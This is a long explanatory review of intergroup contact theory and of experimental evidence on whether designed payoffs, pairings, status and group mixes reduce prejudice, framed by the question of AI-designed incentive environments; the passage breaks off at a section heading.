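# Can AI-designed incentive environments reduce hostility between groups, and is it legitimate to try?

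## Contact theory and designed social environments

An incentive environment is the set of payoffs, pairings, information and rules under which people deal with one another. Schools, employers and city governments have always built such environments. A head teacher decides which pupils share a table, and a factory manager decides whether a bonus goes to the whole shift or to its fastest worker. Software can now make many of these decisions. A platform chooses whose posts a person reads, and a city could let a program match residents to neighbourhood projects and reward them for what their teams finish. Researchers have also built AI planners, programs that learn by trial and error which rules or connections to set for a group in order to raise a chosen score. Suppose someone used such a program to reduce the dislike between two groups in a town. Could it work, and would anyone have the right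 to try?

Intergroup hostility means dislike, distrust or harmful behaviour towards people because of the group they belong to. A person's own group is the ingroup and the other is the outgroup. *Intergroup Contact Theory*, by Müller, Ninković and colleagues, defines prejudice as a negative attitude towards a group and its members, often based on stereotypes and not on direct experience. Discrimination is unequal treatment, and it can occur with or without prejudice. A landlord with nothing against immigrants may still turn them away because he expects the neighbours to complain. A shopkeeper who despises immigrants may serve them politely because the law demands it or because he wants their money. A designer who changes only the rewards might therefore change how people behave without changing their attitudes, and whether that counts as success depends on which of the two the designer set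 out to change.

A designer can set payoffs, pairings, information and rules. Payoffs are what people gain or lose by what they do, as when a teacher gives everyone at a table the same mark for a joint project. Pairings determine who meets whom, as when a university housing office assigns roommates. Information is what people can see about each other and their situation, such as the star rating a passenger reads before getting into a stranger's car. Rules fix what people may do and in what order. For example, the chair of a public meeting may give each side ten minutes to speak. These settings interact, so the effect of putting two rivals at one desk depends on whether they share a mark or only the better of them passes.

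### Allport's conditions and Pettigrew's routes

Most thinking about which settings calm hostility goes back to *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), by the American psychologist Gordon Allport. In the 1930s and 1940s, some writers warned that contact between races would breed suspicion and open conflict, while others thought that prejudice grew because people lived apart. Allport proposed that personal contact between members of different groups reduces prejudice under suitable conditions, an idea known as the contact hypothesis. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) lists the four conditions as Allport's student Thomas Pettigrew refined them: equal status of the groups within the situation, common goals, cooperation between the groups, and the support of authorities, law or custom.

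The phrase "within the situation" matters because the groups may be very unequal outside it, as long as neither is subordinate to the other inside it. Common goals and cooperation are separate conditions. Two sales teams may both want their firm to survive and still spend the year poaching each other's customers. As Müller and colleagues point out, Allport warned that contact could backfire in bad conditions.

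A designer can turn most of these conditions into settings. A shared payoff gives people a common goal. Splitting a job so that neither side can finish it alone makes them cooperate, and pairing people of similar skill gives them roughly equal status, at least while they work together. Support from authorities is harder to arrange, because no setting in a program can supply the backing of a mayor or a priest. Researchers still dispute how much the conditions matter.

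Allport's conditions concern when contact should work. Lowe summarises four routes that Pettigrew proposed in 1998 to explain how it works. People learn about the outgroup and drop false beliefs about it. They change their behaviour, and their attitudes follow. For example, a man who has spent a month helping someone he claims to despise feels discomfort at the mismatch, which psychologists call dissonance, and eases it by revising his opinion. People also make friends in the outgroup, and the friendships improve their attitudes towards it. Finally, they reappraise the ingroup and come to see its norms as only one way of doing things.

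The right design depends on how contact reduces hostility. If it works through learning, the designer should focus on what people find out about each other. If it works through friendship, people need more time together, since few make a friend in one ten-minute match. Incentives seem to fit a third route, in which people change their behaviour and their attitudes follow, but someone who is paid to be pleasant can attribute their behaviour to the payment and may feel no mismatch with their attitudes to resolve.

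### Robbers Cave

Muzafer Sherif, a Turkish-born social psychologist who had seen war and mass killing as a child, made the best-known attempt to create hostility between groups and then repair it. He and Carolyn Wood Sherif, his wife and colleague, ran three summer camps for boys between 1949 and 1954. The camp setting was her idea, according to *Necessarily collectivistic* (Platow and Hunter, 2014). Muzafer Sherif thought Allport looked too much inside individuals for the causes of prejudice. He believed that groups come to hate each other when one can gain only at the other's expense, even if their members are ordinary, well-adjusted people.

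For a 1954 camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma, Muzafer Sherif's team picked boys of about eleven who had never met. All came from settled, middle-class Protestant families and did well at school, so old grudges or unhappy homes could not explain what followed. The researchers posed as camp staff and kept two groups of boys apart until each had its own leaders, habits, flag and name, the Rattlers and the Eagles.

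In *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1954) describe how they then created conflict between the groups. They announced a tournament in which the winning group would receive a trophy, with a medal and a four-bladed knife for each member, and the losers would get nothing. Everyone could see who won at baseball and tug-of-war, but staff alone judged the cabin inspections, skits and treasure hunt, and they used those points to keep the totals close. At meals, they made a show of raising the scores on a chart. The Eagles won the deciding treasure hunt in 8 minutes 38 seconds, against 10 minutes 15 seconds for the other group. Staff had arranged the hunt to favour the Eagles, who had already lost two homesick members and might have broken up if defeated.

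The boys then escalated the conflict themselves, with some help from the staff. After losing the first tug-of-war, the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag, and the staff timed the next breakfast so that the Rattlers would reach the field first and find the burned flag. Fist fights followed. One injured Rattler, who had missed the start of the first baseball game, yelled insults at the Eagles before he had talked with any of them.

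Next the team tried contact alone. On seven occasions, for between 15 minutes and about an hour, the groups ate, watched films or let off Fourth of July firecrackers in the same place while the adults kept their distance. As Sherif and colleagues had predicted, this did not help. The boys sat by group and traded insults. When a Rattler noticed that the pencils at one session were "Eagle" brand, he dropped his, and most of the others did the same. The seventh meeting, a lunch, turned into a food fight. This failure is about as consistent with Allport's theory as with Sherif's. The boys met as equals, but they had no common goal, nothing to cooperate on and no visible adult approval, because the staff deliberately walked away.

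The staff then introduced a series of what Sherif, in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, called superordinate goals, which both groups badly want and neither can reach alone. They shut the valve on the camp's water tank, put two boulders over it and stuffed the tap with sacking. Thirsty boys from both groups worked on the tap for three quarters of an hour, taking turns and lending knives, and some wandered off together to catch lizards. At supper that evening, the groups threw food at each other again.

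The staff next offered a film that cost $15, more than the camp would pay, and the boys voted that each group should contribute $3.50. Each of the nine Eagles therefore paid 39 cents and each of the eleven Rattlers 31 cents, which the boys accepted as fair because they were still thinking in terms of groups. On an overnight trip, the staff pretended that the truck meant to fetch lunch had broken down. The boys tied their tug-of-war rope to the bumper and pulled, at first with the groups mostly on separate lines and then thoroughly mixed. The next day they all crowded into one truck to visit Arkansas, alternating between the Rattlers' songs and the Eagles' songs.

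Sherif's measurements are consistent with this account. During the conflict almost no boy named a friend in the other group. Afterwards 23 per cent of the friends named by one group, and 36 per cent of those named by the other, were in the opposing group, though most friendships were still within the groups. The harshest ratings, such as that all of the other group were "stinkers" or "sneaky", fell from 21 to 1.5 per cent of one group's ratings and from 36.5 to 6 per cent of the other's.

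These are big changes for about a week's work. But there were only twenty boys, their quarrel was days old, and nothing lasting was at stake. Sherif also did not run a second camp in which the tournament ended and no shared task followed, so some of the drop in hostility may have come from the end of the competition.

### The camp that Sherif abandoned

A year earlier, Sherif had tried and failed to produce the same quarrel at Middle Grove, New York. The boys spent their first days together and made friends. The staff then split the friends between two groups, the Panthers and the Pythons, and set the groups against each other.

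*The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) reconstructs the events from archives and interviews with former campers. When a winning team congratulated its opponents on their sportsmanship, a counsellor called the boys "soft". Staff pulled down a tent, hoping that one group would blame the other, but the boys accused the adults of favouritism. A rumour spread that the camp was an experiment in which the boys were expected to fight, and then one of them found a staff notebook full of observations. *Dirty mirror or focal lens* (Perry, 2016), a doctoral thesis written partly as literary journalism, describes groups that had barely formed before the contest began. One boy admitted to faking illness to go home, and Sherif's team brought the tournament forward because several Panthers wanted to leave. The prize was again a set of knives, which the boys badly wanted.

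Sherif's team wrote that the boys did not turn on each other because they blamed the camp administration for their frustrations, which ended the study. Bazar, an assistant director of the National Museum of Psychology, likewise writes in the history *Journey to Robbers Cave* that the boys discovered the set-up. Platow and Hunter put more weight on the friendships, arguing that boys who already thought of the whole camp as "us" took the competition as a friendly one. They also cite a separate replication from 1983 with the same result. *Them and Us* (2018), a review of Perry's later book on the camps in the Dublin Review of Books, also points to the boys' upbringing. They had learned fair play in the Scouts and Little League, and Sherif complained in his notebook about the "American sportsmanship norm".

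Early friendship can't be enough by itself to prevent conflict, though the friendship explanation is attractive to a designer because it suggests an easy fix, mixing people before they compete. Bazar writes that staff at the 1949 camp also let friendships form and then split up the friends, and the conflict came as planned. Comparing 1953 with 1954 doesn't settle whether friendship made the difference, because the team changed several things at once. For Robbers Cave, they dropped the getting-to-know-you phase and also looked for athletic boys, who they thought would compete harder.

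Historians have mostly concluded that the adults were part of the experiment. Perry writes that staff supplied the matches for flag burning, whereas Sherif and colleagues wrote that one of the Eagles found them. The Dublin Review of Books reports that Herbert Kelman, a psychologist who worked on the 1953 camp and then left, thought Robbers Cave was more choreography than a test of a theory. Platow and Hunter accept that the studies had faults but defend their main lessons, including the one about shared goals.

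Kelman's criticism seems right, but it matters less for the question of design than for Sherif's theory of conflict. Adults who controlled food, water, prizes and scores steered one set of boys into a quarrel and out again. This shows that such steering is possible under a degree of control that few schools and no cities have. The 1953 camp is the more useful warning. Much the same prizes and tricks failed on boys who had other loyalties and worked out what the adults were doing, and the boys then directed their resentment at the designers.

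### What a fair test needs

Sherif based his later conclusions on the 1949 and 1954 camps and gave the failed 1953 camp only a footnote. This need not imply bad faith, since he had mentioned the failure openly. But when researchers write up the attempts that worked and set aside the others, readers will think the method more reliable than it is. Later researchers relied on three safeguards, or at least habits, that Sherif's camps lacked.

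Random assignment helps separate the effects of contact from differences that existed beforehand. Müller and colleagues recount a survey of white sailors in the US Merchant Marine in the 1940s. Sailors who had never shipped with a Black crewmate scored highest on prejudice, and those who had made four or more voyages with one scored lowest. Sailing together may have changed them, or less prejudiced men may have been more willing to join a mixed crew, and we cannot tell from a survey which explanation is right. In a randomized experiment, a lottery decides who gets the contact, so those who get it and those who do not differ at the start only by chance. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the contact is the likely cause.

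Preregistration deals with the 1953 problem. Researchers publicly record their main outcomes before they analyse the results, so others can see which studies went unreported. It also shows whether researchers replaced a disappointing outcome with a more favourable one, or p-hacked, meaning they tried one analysis after another until something looked significant.

The third habit is to report an effect size, meaning how much an intervention changed the outcome, in units that allow comparison between studies. The usual unit is the standard deviation, written σ, which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. An effect of 1σ is very large. Lowe estimates that contact without training or other help has an average effect of 0.08σ in preregistered experiments. If people divide evenly on a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so 0.08σ is 0.08 ×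 0.5 = 0.04, or four percentage points. For example, if 50 in every 100 people would welcome a neighbour from the other group without the contact, 54 would with it.

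## How much contact reduces prejudice on average

Lowe's estimate of 0.08σ is less than a fifth of the figure that researchers relied on twenty years ago, which came from Pettigrew and Tropp's *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006). A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. This one covered 515 studies from the 1940s to 2000, with about 250,000 participants in 38 countries. In 94 per cent of its samples, people with more contact were less prejudiced.

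Pettigrew and Tropp found an average correlation between contact and prejudice of about −0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. A correlation r is usually converted to an effect in standard deviations with the formula 2r / √(1 − r²). Ignoring the minus sign, that gives 0.42 / √(1 − 0.044) = 0.43σ. In the earlier example of people who would welcome a neighbour from the other group, an effect of this size would raise the share from 50 per cent to more than 70.

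Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, re-examined the same collection after many psychologists had taken the matter as settled, and found that only 5 per cent of the studies had assigned contact at random. Another 71 per cent were surveys, which have the same weakness as the survey of merchant sailors. The remaining 24 per cent compared people who had been through a contact programme with people who had not, without assigning them at random. One such study compared a single class of high-IQ children, who met disabled people during a four-week teaching unit, with a single class that did not. Of the randomised studies, only eight measured anything a day or more after the contact, and three of those concerned race.

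Pettigrew and Tropp had anticipated some of this. They reported that neither self-selection nor selective publication seemed to explain their result, and that the more rigorous studies found larger effects, where a sceptic would expect smaller ones.

Paluck and colleagues then collected studies that assigned contact at random and measured outcomes at least a day after the contact began. By July 2016 they could find just 27. The average effect was 0.39σ, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.23 to 0.55σ. The results favoured contact in 24 of 27 comparisons. If contact had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, 24 or more would favour contact about once in 40,000 tries.

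Limiting the analysis to randomized studies hardly changed the estimate. This doesn't fully vindicate Pettigrew and Tropp, because random assignment protects against only one kind of bias.

### How selective reporting inflates an average

Suppose the true effect of contact is 0.08σ, and a hundred teams each test it on 200 people, half with contact and half without. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.14σ. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 0.28σ. About eight of the hundred teams would get a positive estimate that large by luck, and those eight estimates would average 0.34σ. If only those eight teams publish, readers will think the effect is about four times its true size. With 10,000 people per team, the standard error would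 be 0.02σ, so nearly every team would get a significant result and the published average would be about right.

Journals that prefer significant results worsen the file drawer problem, in which studies that find no effect go unpublished. P-hacking similarly biases the results of a single study. A team that measures twelve attitudes and builds its paper around the two that changed may sincerely think it is reporting what matters.

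Selective reporting tends to leave a trace, because small studies need large estimates to reach significance. Paluck and colleagues fitted a line through their 27 results:

estimated effect = −0.014 + 2.09 × standard error

The line predicts an effect of 0.40σ for a study with a standard error of 0.2, and −0.014σ, essentially zero, for an infinitely large study with a standard error of zero. But the confidence interval for that last figure runs from −0.46 to 0.43σ, so the line is weak evidence by itself. Small studies might also show bigger effects for reasons other than bias, such as targeting kinds of prejudice that are easier to shift. The studies of prejudice against disabled people found especially large effects, and without them the average falls to 0.20σ.

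Paluck and colleagues also compared the three studies whose researchers had published a pre-analysis plan, a detailed account of the intended statistics written before the analysis, with the rest. The average effect was 0.016σ in those three and 0.451σ in the others. The three had little else in common. They tested doorstep conversations in Miami, shared rooms in the Norwegian army, and computer classes for young Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria. I wouldn't put much weight on 0.016σ as an estimate of anything, but the contrast is hard to reconcile with the claim that rigour makes the effect larger.

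*Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026) pools a larger set of 61 randomised experiments on face-to-face contact, with 209 outcomes and more than 30,000 people, and reports an average effect of 0.29σ. The average was 0.22σ in a 2024 draft, which covered 44 papers. There are warning signs again. Less precise studies report larger effects, and the ratios of estimates to their standard errors bunch just above 1.96, as they would if some researchers had adjusted their analyses until their results became statistically significant.

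Clochard then estimated what the average would be without selective reporting, using two methods. Limit meta-analysis fits this equation to the results:

d = β + √(s² + ω²) × (α + ε)

Here d is a study's estimate, s its standard error, ω the spread of true effects between studies, and ε random noise. The term α measures how far imprecise studies overshoot. Setting s to zero leaves β + αω, the expected result of a perfectly precise study, which is 0.24σ. Right-truncated meta-analysis gives a lower estimate of 0.17σ, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.43σ. It excludes every significant positive result, since researchers may have p-hacked those, and infers the whole distribution from the rest. Both methods assume that the bias has a particular form, and the corrections will be off if it doesn't. Still, neither reduces the estimated effect to zero, and the preregistered experiments in the collection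 average 0.15σ.

### Starting from the registries

Lowe searched the registries where researchers preregister experiments, rather than trying to correct the published record. A keyword search gave 2,483 entries, of which 53 were eligible contact experiments. Lowe then looked for their results, published or not, and found them for 41 experiments, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. Of the other twelve, five had stopped for practical reasons such as trouble with recruitment, two had not finished collecting data, three had finished only in the previous 18 months, and the researchers behind the last two did not reply. This leaves little room for unreported failures.

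Lowe also counted only the outcomes that researchers had named beforehand as primary. Thirteen experiments appear in both Lowe's collection and Clochard's 2024 draft, and for these Clochard's average was 0.12σ and Lowe's 0.04σ. Other coding choices may explain some of the gap, but it suggests that registering an experiment is not enough to prevent an inflated average if a reviewer uses whichever outcomes the paper emphasises. In Lowe's data, small experiments do not report larger effects, and test statistics do not bunch just above 1.96, the 5% significance threshold.

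Lowe separates clean contact, where only the mix of groups differs, from bundled contact, where something else differs too. A lottery that puts footballers into mixed or single-group teams creates clean contact. A vocational course in Afghanistan that locals took alongside migrants is bundled, because the comparison group got no course. Clean contact had an average effect of 0.08σ in 25 experiments (interval 0.02 to 0.14σ) and bundled contact 0.13σ in 22 (0.08 to 0.19σ), with some experiments allowing both comparisons. The extra 0.05σ may not come from the added training, because the two effects do not reliably differ within the experiments that allow both comparisons. Experiments that met all of Allport's conditions found no larger effects than the rest. Effects on attitudes to the whole outgroup were weaker than effects involving the people met. Online contact, which Clochard left out,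 had larger effects than contact in person.

### What the next programme might do

An average of 0.08σ could mean that contact helps a little everywhere, or that it helps a lot in some places and backfires in others. A town council deciding whether to run a programme needs to know which. Lowe's hierarchical model separates the two possibilities. With d for the estimate from experiment k, s for its standard error and θ for the true effect in that setting, it has two levels:

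dₖ ~ N(θₖ, sₖ²)

θₖ ~ N(μ, ω²)

The first line means that each estimate falls around the true effect for its own setting, on a bell curve whose width is the standard error. The second means that the true effects differ from setting to setting, on a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation ω. The statistician works out μ and ω from the estimates. If the results of 25 experiments differ by more than their standard errors can explain, ω accounts for the extra variation.

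One way to estimate μ is to take a weighted average in which each experiment's weight is 1 / (s² + ω²). Because every weight includes ω², a very large experiment can't dominate the average. A Dutch experiment with 114 participants gets about 1 per cent of the total weight, and a Hungarian one with 2,776 pupils, 24 times as many, gets only about 5 per cent. This is sensible if effects really differ between settings, since even a perfect measurement in Hungary would be just one draw from the second bell curve. Lowe also estimated the model by Bayesian methods, starting from a deliberately vague prior guess about μ and ω, and got similar results.

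The model then gives a predictive interval, the range in which the true effect of a programme in a new setting should fall 95 per cent of the time. The confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.14σ is much narrower because it describes only the average effect. For clean contact, ω² is about 0.02 and the standard error of μ is about 0.03, so the standard deviation for a new setting is √(0.02 + 0.03²) ≈ 0.145. The predictive interval is 0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.145, or about −0.20 to 0.36σ, close to Lowe's −0.2 to 0.35σ.

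Lowe concludes that about three-quarters of future programmes would have positive effects, so about a quarter would make relations worse. The simple calculation above gives 29 per cent. Much of this harm would be slight. By the same calculation, about one programme in nine would do more than 0.1σ of harm, and one in five would do more than 0.2σ of good. These estimates are consistent with Clochard's finding that only 8 of 209 outcomes were significantly negative, because a trial of ordinary size will seldom detect a small negative effect.

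These figures assume that true effects follow a bell curve and that new programmes resemble the ones researchers have tested. The spread of effects may be more useful to a designer than the average, because someone who could predict which programmes would land in the top fifth would do far better than 0.08σ. Nobody can do this reliably yet. Clochard used an algorithm to pick the features, such as length of contact or type of prejudice, that best predicted an experiment's effect. The five it picked explained less than 30 per cent of the variation.

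### Surveys that follow the same people

Experiments are short, and some psychologists have put more trust in panel surveys, which question the same people several times over months or years. If people who have more contact in one year become friendlier by the next, contact seems to be the cause. *A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence for causal intergroup contact* (Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) tested this inference by running three statistical models on the same 31 datasets, which came from 21 published studies and covered 33,348 people.

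Contact researchers have mostly used the cross-lagged panel model. Writing A for a person's attitude to the outgroup, C for their contact with it and t for the survey round, its main equation is:

Aₜ₊₁ = a × Aₜ + b × Cₜ + error

The number b is meant to be the effect of contact. The model controls for the attitude a person reported in the previous survey, but not for lasting traits that shape both contact and attitudes. For example, an open-minded woman with many immigrant friends might answer the first survey in a bad mood and report a colder attitude than usual. By the second survey she is back to normal, and an analyst using this model will attribute her warmer attitude to her friends. Friehs and colleagues give the opposite case of a strongly authoritarian person, who has little contact and unfriendly attitudes in every survey.

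The full-forward model adds contact and attitudes from all earlier rounds. With three rounds, it predicts attitudes in the third from attitudes and contact in the first two. Several rounds capture a person's lasting traits better than one does, so the estimated effect of contact includes less of those traits' influence.

The random-intercept model splits each person's answers into a stable personal level and a deviation from it, and fits the equation above to the deviations only. It therefore tests whether people who have more contact than usual for them are later friendlier than usual for them. This removes the effect of stable traits, as long as their influence stays constant.

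| Model | What it holds constant | Effect of positive or neutral contact | Effect of negative contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-lagged | The previous attitude | 0.054 (0.032 to 0.075) | −0.060 (−0.102 to −0.017) |
| Full-forward | Attitudes and contact in all earlier rounds | 0.019 (−0.026 to 0.065) | −0.041 (−0.083 to 0.001) |
| Random-intercept | Each person's own stable level of both | 0.008 (−0.006 to 0.021) | −0.028 (−0.067 to 0.010) |

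The effects are on a correlation scale, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. Only the cross-lagged model yields effects that differ reliably from zero, but it fit the data adequately in just one of the 31 datasets, while the random-intercept model did so in 28. People's stable levels of contact and attitude correlated at 0.31, so people with more contact do tend to like the outgroup more, but changes in a person's contact hardly predict later changes in their attitude. Most of what the older panel studies reported as an effect of contact was probably a lasting difference between people.

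Friehs and colleagues do not conclude that contact fails. They estimate that only about a quarter of the datasets were large enough to detect effects of the usual small size, though pooling them helps. A more serious worry is that the surveys mostly captured ordinary ups and downs among people whose habits of contact were already settled. A first encounter, or a sudden change such as starting university, might have a much larger effect. And if a friendship at the age of twelve changed someone for good, a random-intercept model that starts at fifteen will count the change as part of their stable level. So we can learn little from the panel evidence about what happens when a designer brings strangers together for the first time, but it does remove one reason for believing the larger figures.

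### The case for small gains

Defenders of contact have fair objections to the preregistered trials. None of Lowe's 41 experiments concerns race relations, the problem Allport started from. The median experiment involved one hour of contact, and in half of the experiments participants met only one member of the outgroup. Few people would expect so little contact to undo a lifetime of prejudice. Most of the trials also randomise individuals, who then go home to the same village as the control group. The measured effect will be too small if the control group hears about the new friendships and becomes less prejudiced too, or if participants hold back because their neighbours have not changed.

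The complaint about duration is the weakest of these. Lowe found no sign that longer contact works better, and the ten clean trials that lasted at least four hours and met Allport's conditions had an average effect of 0.05σ (−0.04 to 0.13σ). The complaint about randomising individuals is stronger, because only a few trials have tested whole communities.

Contact may also work no worse than other methods, which have not been tested as strictly. Lowe cites a 2021 review of 418 experiments on reducing prejudice of every kind, which found that most tested brief, light interventions and that there were the same signs of selective publication.

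Cost also matters. Researchers in Hungary randomised the seating plans of school classes, so that some pupils spent months beside a classmate of another ethnicity or gender. A school can do this for almost nothing, and a government could do it for millions of children. Lowe argues that even an effect of 0.05σ would be worth having at that price. On a question that divides pupils evenly, that is 2.5 percentage points, or 25,000 changed answers in a million.

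The Hungarian trials did not find that gain, however. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero, though the interval for the gender trial, −0.08 to 0.09σ, includes 0.05σ. Clochard notes that none of the 61 papers in that collection calculated how much a given sum of money reduces prejudice. Scale also multiplies small harms as well as small benefits, and a government that rolled out an untested seating plan to a million children would have perhaps a one in four chance of making things slightly worse.

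To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.05σ, a trial needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300 people in each of the treatment and control groups, and more if whole classes or villages are assigned together. A single school or town can't find out whether its own programme has an effect this small, good or bad, but a national school system or a large online platform could.

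## Which goals, rewards and group mixes make contact work or backfire

Detecting an effect of 0.05σ takes a trial of more than 12,000 people, so most schools and towns have to take their designs from experiments elsewhere. In the most useful experiments, researchers randomised both whether people met and some feature of the contact, such as who shared a reward or which group was larger. Only about one in three of the 41 preregistered experiments that Lowe collected tested more than one type of contact.

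### Teammates, opponents and pay

Lowe ran cricket leagues in India, where caste, a hereditary social rank, still divides many villages. Lowe randomly assigned men to single-caste or mixed-caste teams and also drew their opponents at random, so chance decided how many men of other castes each player played with and against. Teammates share a goal and opponents have conflicting ones, so the leagues tested the effect of common goals while the sport and its rules stayed the same.

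Having teammates from other castes strongly improved how men behaved towards other castes. When picking a team for a future match, players whose teammates had all been from other castes chose roughly 50 per cent more other-caste players. Playing against other castes seemed to do slight harm, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Lowe had not preregistered the comparison between opponents, and the 0.08σ average excludes it.

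Lowe also randomised how players were paid. Some teams earned performance pay as a team, so every man gained when a teammate played well. In others, each man earned money for his own performance, which gave teammates a reason to compete with each other. Mixed teams had similar effects under both schemes, although Allport's cooperation condition suggests that team pay should work better. Lowe concludes that once people share a goal, a little competition between them does not undo the benefit. This is plausible for cricket, where a side wins or loses together however the organiser divides the money. It may not hold in a call centre where individual bonuses are the only reward and workers have no shared goal.

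### Tasks that need everyone

In a factory, the machinery determines how much workers have to cooperate. Ghosh (2023), in *Religious Divisions and Production Technology*, randomly assigned 586 men at a bakery-products plant in West Bengal, India, to all-Hindu or mixed Hindu-Muslim teams and kept the teams together for four months. Muslims made up 35 to 40 per cent of a typical mixed team, about twice their share of the workforce.

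Research assistants with stopwatches measured how many minutes in every ten the men at each station depended continuously on one another. In what Ghosh calls high-dependency tasks, they did so for nine or ten minutes. In one such task, men stand at a fast conveyor belt and each lifts off every second or third piece. If one man falls behind, the supervisor has to slow the machine for everyone, and nobody can take a break unless his teammates cover for him. In low-dependency tasks, the average was two minutes. In the mixing room, for example, one man weighs ingredients, another arranges the flour buckets and a third does the mixing, and each can pause without immediately stopping the others.

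Some production lines had mixed teams only in high-dependency tasks, and the others only in low-dependency tasks. The lines with mixed high-dependency teams produced about 5 per cent less over the four months. Ghosh estimates that this would cost the firm up to 225,000 rupees ($2,725) a shift if every line worked that way. The gap narrowed from more than 20 per cent to less than 1 per cent by the end. Supervisors' daily ratings of each team suggest that the loss came from the mixed high-dependency teams, and that mixing did no detectable harm in low-dependency ones. But the difference between the two kinds of task is less certain in the ratings than in the output figures, because chance alone would produce a difference that large on the raw five-point scale about 30 per cent of the time.

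The Hindu workers' attitudes to Muslims improved mainly in the high-dependency teams, where mixing had lowered output, and changed little or not at all in the low-dependency teams. The firm paid a flat monthly wage with no bonus for getting on, so the men's reason to get on came from the task itself.

Ghosh attributes this to what each group expected of the other. About half of the Hindus had been working in all-Hindu teams, and 43 per cent had no contact with Muslims outside work, while only 9 per cent of the Muslims had no contact with Hindus outside work. Ghosh argues that many Hindus wrongly assumed Muslims worked less hard, and that this assumption mattered only in tasks where workers depended heavily on each other's effort.

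Suppose, using invented numbers, that working hard for a day takes 2 points of effort from a Hindu worker, and that a good day is worth 5 points to him, perhaps because it improves his chance of promotion. A good day usually requires his Muslim partner to work hard too. If he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of that, he expects 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points from working hard, which is less than the 2 points of effort, so he slacks. He will work hard once he puts the chance above 2/5, or 40 per cent. His partner can change his mind by working hard anyway, because luck affects output and the Hindu will see more good days than he would expect with a lazy partner.

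Ignoring those few good days, the Muslim loses 2 points a day until he persuades his partner and gains 5 − 2 = 3 points a day afterwards. If persuasion takes 30 days, he has lost 60 points and needs another 20 days to recover them, so the effort is worth making only if the team lasts more than 50 days. A manager who reshuffles the teams every week removes the reason to make that effort. Ghosh suggests that this is why earlier studies of workplaces with frequent team changes found no such improvement.

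Ghosh's other findings fit this account. Muslims were more willing than Hindus to give up their breaks for teammates, especially Hindu ones. Teams whose Hindu members had already worked with Muslims lost little or no output. However, much of the evidence on attitudes and breaks comes from a phone survey at the end of the study, because the pandemic prevented visits, and people may overstate their tolerance. At least at the start of the study, the men's stated attitudes matched their results on a test that infers bias from how people associate names with jobs.

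If Ghosh is right, the Muslim minority bore the burden of the improvement. They worked harder and gave up rest for colleagues who, at first, were likely to blame them when output was low. The benefit also depended on events outside the factory. After India passed a citizenship law that critics consider anti-Muslim, and riots followed in New Delhi, mixing reduced output in the low-dependency teams as well.

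### Equal standing

Status is hard to randomise face to face, because people can usually guess each other's class from an accent or shoes. Greene, Rossiter and colleagues (2025), in *Interacting as equals reduces partisan polarization in Mexico*, randomised it online, with 1,227 pairs of people who sympathised with opposing parties. Partners spent ten minutes answering trivia questions and discussing whether citizens value friendship or professional success more. The researchers told some pairs that both partners' answers would count equally towards a joint reward, and others that only one partner's answers would count.

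Both versions made people behave more tolerantly towards supporters of the other party straight afterwards. Three weeks later, only the effect of equal status remained. Lowe takes this to suggest that the conditions of contact may matter more for how long an effect lasts than for how big it is at first. If so, an organiser who surveys people as they leave will not be able to tell a good design from a poor one.

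The inequality in this experiment was mild, since nobody's partner was also their landlord or employer. The experiment still closely fits Allport's condition, which requires only equal status within the situation.

### How many from each group

An organiser who puts Hindus and Muslims in the same team must also decide how many of each to include. Lowe, Ghosh and colleagues tested two mixes with 412 adolescent boys in West Bengal. Some went to a two-week youth camp and the rest formed a control group. Camp teams had either eight Hindus and two Muslims or five of each.

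The even split gives each Hindu five Muslim teammates instead of two, but each Muslim five Hindu teammates instead of eight. With two groups and a fixed team size, changing the mix can't increase contact for both groups at once. Boys with more teammates from the other religion were 0.22 standard deviations less willing to play with a stranger from that religion, mainly because of the effect on Hindus. Across all the main outcomes, more contact had negative effects on Hindus and positive, though imprecisely estimated, effects on Muslims. Both results favour the uneven teams, which give Hindus less contact and Muslims more.

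Attending either kind of camp was still better than not attending. On a combined index of intergroup relations, Hindu campers scored 0.15σ higher than the control group and Muslim campers 0.1σ higher. Lectures on an inclusive idea of the nation seem to have helped, while singing and dancing in unison did little. The camps had no single-religion teams, so the researchers could not measure how the first few Muslim teammates affected a Hindu boy. Those teammates may have helped even if the next three did harm.

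Evidence from much larger communities points the same way. Lowe describes how Bazzi and colleagues used a resettlement programme in Indonesia to study how the size of ethnic groups affects integration, which they measured partly by whether families spoke the national language at home. People integrated more in communities with many small groups than in those with a few large ones.

Two common indices measure how these communities differ. Fractionalisation is 1 − Σs², where s is each group's share of the population. It is the chance that two randomly chosen residents belong to different groups. Polarisation is 4Σs²(1 − s), which reaches its maximum of 1 when the population is split evenly between two groups. A town of two equal groups has a fractionalisation of 0.5 and a polarisation of 1, while a town of ten equal groups has a fractionalisation of 0.9 and a polarisation of 0.36. The second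 town is more diverse, but its residents are less likely to see local life as a contest between two sides, and someone who sticks to their own group will have few people to talk to.

Anderberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in Germany, where native pupils favoured their own group most when immigrants made up about half of their peers. Neither they nor Bazzi and colleagues assigned people to groups by lottery, so their evidence is weaker than that from the camps. An even split is not always harmful. The bakery's mixed teams were fairly close to even, and the cricketers whose teammates all came from other castes were keen to play with men from other castes again.

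The local population also limits what a designer can do. Suppose a town has 80 Hindu and 20 Muslim volunteers for ten teams of ten. If every team has two Muslims, every Hindu has Muslim teammates. If the organiser wants teams that are half Hindu and half Muslim, there are only enough Muslims for four, and the other 60 Hindus end up in all-Hindu teams.

### Programmes that did nothing or did harm

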